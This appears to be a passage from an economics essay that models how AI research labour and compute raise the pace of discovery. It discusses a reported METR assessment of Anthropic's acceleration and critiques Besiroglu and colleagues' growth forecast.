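To see what this does to the elasticity, let E be experimental compute and N the work of AI researchers, in units of one human researcher:

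new knowledge per period = θ · A^φ · E^a · (L + N)^b

If N is proportional to inference compute, a 1% increase in both kinds of compute raises new knowledge by a + b · N/(L + N) per cent. The table uses a = 0.15 and b = 0.30.

| AI's share of research labour | Elasticity for all research compute | Elasticity for human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
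| 90% | 0.42 | 0.03 |

An older estimate is therefore too low for a general increase in compute. It also misses the effect of moving compute between uses. Suppose a laboratory keeps its total compute fixed but raises the share used for coding-agent inference from 0.2% to 20%, and the agents' work rises from 1% to 100% of the human staff's. Experiments lose a fifth of their compute, which lowers output by 3%, but the extra labour more than offsets this, and new knowledge per period rises by 19%. Applying the older estimate would give no change, because total compute is the same.

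The older figure may instead be too high for a laboratory that buys only inference compute, because the elasticity for inference alone, b · N/(L + N), stays below 0.15 until AI does half of the research labour.

This version of the equation also assumes AI can replace people on every task. In Tadepalli's model, AI can't do some tasks, and these limit how much compute can raise research effort. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited inference compute raises research effort about sixfold at his preferred degree of substitution between tasks.

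### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is changing the pace of AI research comes from a METR study of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

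Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Combined with the 1.9 estimate, that would mean AI has added roughly 0.7 times the earlier pace to the rate of improvement.

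*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in the compute Anthropic used to train its models. If bigger training runs produced half of the earlier rise in the index and still add as much each year, progress from everything else must have become 2.8 times as fast.

With an elasticity of 0.15, even the measured acceleration would have been hard to foresee, because research compute would have had to reach 72 times its earlier trend to speed up discovery 1.9-fold. With an elasticity of 0.30, the value in the table when AI does half of the labour, compute would have had to reach between eight and nine times that trend.

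We can't turn METR's finding into a new value for the elasticity, though. "AI" here includes better models as well as more computing power to run them, and a better model does more research with the same number of operations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

### Testing for a break

An economist can test whether the elasticity has changed by estimating it separately before and after a chosen date. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.022, as the pooled vision estimate without a trend does, the test could detect a change of about 0.06. With standard errors of 0.10, which are more realistic for a few companies over a year or two, the change would have to be nearly 0.28 to be detectable.

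The date tested for a break should come from outside the output data, such as the day a company gave its researchers a new agent. Trying every possible date and keeping the one with the largest change will often find a break by chance, so this requires a stricter test. Emberson fitted breakpoints to agent use, which is an input, so a break there could occur without any change in the elasticity. Even a well-chosen date can mislead if other causes acted at the same time. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and a test that put the break at that point would attribute their effect to AI.

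A more informative test adds the agents' work to the researchers' and re-estimates the equation. If the same a and b then fit both periods, the new labour explains the break. If they don't, something else has changed, perhaps the quality of the agents or the value of experiments. The companies have much of the necessary data. OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks agent use, its cost relative to staff, how researchers spend their time, the number of experiments and a capability index. The test would also need monthly figures for experimental compute, preferably from several companies.

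### The growth formula

Besiroglu and colleagues' growth model treats research compute as ordinary capital. The economy saves a constant fraction of its income, and constant fractions of its capital and its workers go to research. In the long run, capital grows as fast as total output, which is the growth rate of knowledge, g, plus that of the population, n. For knowledge to grow steadily, the exponents must satisfy

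(1 − φ) · g = a · (g + n) + b · n

and solving for g gives

g = (a + b)/(1 − a − φ) · n

The compute elasticity, a, appears twice because more compute produces more knowledge, which makes the economy richer, and a richer economy buys more compute. With φ = 0.5 and b = 0.4, values that Besiroglu and colleagues took from earlier work, raising a from 0.05 to 0.176 increases growth from 1.0 to about 1.8 times population growth.

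Their forecast is higher still, with productivity growing 2.1% to 2.4% a year if deep learning spread throughout American research, compared with an average of 1.2% between 1948 and 2021. With population growth of 1% a year, the formula gives those figures only if a is between 0.21 and 0.24, well above the 0.145 and 0.176 in the pooled regressions.

The difference comes from the cost shares. Besiroglu and colleagues took compute's share of an ideal research budget from the vision regressions, where b is 0.28 to 0.30, and applied it in a model where b is 0.4. With a larger b, a must also be larger to keep the share the same. The table compares their forecast with two calculations that use the estimated a directly.

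| Source of the parameters | a | b | Productivity growth with 1% population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-compute research, for comparison | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.0% |
| Published forecast | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.4 | 2.1% to 2.4% |
| a from the vision data, b from earlier work | 0.145 to 0.176 | 0.4 | 1.5% to 1.8% |
| Both from the vision data | 0.145 to 0.176 | 0.28 to 0.30 | 1.2% to 1.5% |

Most of the predicted acceleration disappears when both elasticities come from the same regressions. The index of researchers' track records has no natural unit, and its scale affects the ratio of a to b as well as the individual numbers, so the lack of a unit is not a reason to trust the ratio more than either number.

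The comparison with history is also flawed because knowledge in the paper's model multiplies only the contribution of workers, whereas the historical 1.2% is growth in total factor productivity, which covers workers and capital together. If capital earns a third of national income, 2.1% to 2.4% growth in knowledge means 1.4% to 1.6% growth in total factor productivity. That is up to a third faster than the historical average, rather than nearly twice as fast.

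### Adoption, constant elasticities and unlimited capital

The forecast assumes that all research becomes as dependent on compute as computer vision. Partial adoption would bring less than a proportional share of the gain, because a higher a also strengthens the feedback loop. If half of research moved from a = 0.05 to a = 0.176, the average of 0.113 would imply growth of 1.33 times population growth. That is 42% of the gain from full adoption. If only a fifth of research moved, the share would be 15%. Besiroglu and colleagues say that nobody knows how fast deep learning is spreading through research, and that some areas may not be able to use it. The backlogs in the Google survey suggest that even widespread adoption won't be enough if experiments can't keep pace.

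The forecast also depends on φ. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply a long-run return to research of about 0.29. If a + b is 0.45, φ must then be about −0.55, not 0.5. At that value, raising a from 0.05 to 0.176 would increase growth by 40% instead of 78%.

The forecast could be too low if AI does some of the research labour. With a = 0.176 and b = 0.4, the elasticity for all research compute would reach 0.5 once AI did about four-fifths of that labour. If φ = 0.5, the formula's denominator would then be zero, and growth would keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which AI makes research increasingly capital-intensive until no people are needed. The formula can't describe the path to that point, because it assumes that every elasticity is constant.

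Capital in the model can grow without limit as the economy gets richer. At a = 0.176, research compute grows 2.8 times as fast as the population. If shortages of power or chips limited compute growth to 1% a year, the same rate as the population, knowledge would grow by 1.15% a year instead of 1.8%. If compute didn't grow, knowledge would grow by 0.8% a year.

Falling prices have made compute grow much faster than the model allows. Computing power in the United States doubled about every two years, or 35% a year in logarithms. If research compute grew at that rate, then even with a = 0.05, the equation would predict knowledge growth of (0.05 · 35 + 0.4 · 1)/0.5 = 4.3% a year, several times the actual rate. So either the economy-wide elasticity of compute is well below 0.05 or φ is well below 0.5, and either would reduce the forecast.

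The formula gives the growth rate that the economy eventually reaches, but the economy approaches it very slowly. Suppose growth starts at 1.0%, a rises to 0.176 and capital always keeps up with output. Unless the switch causes an immediate jump in discoveries, growth takes about 180 years to get halfway to 1.8%.
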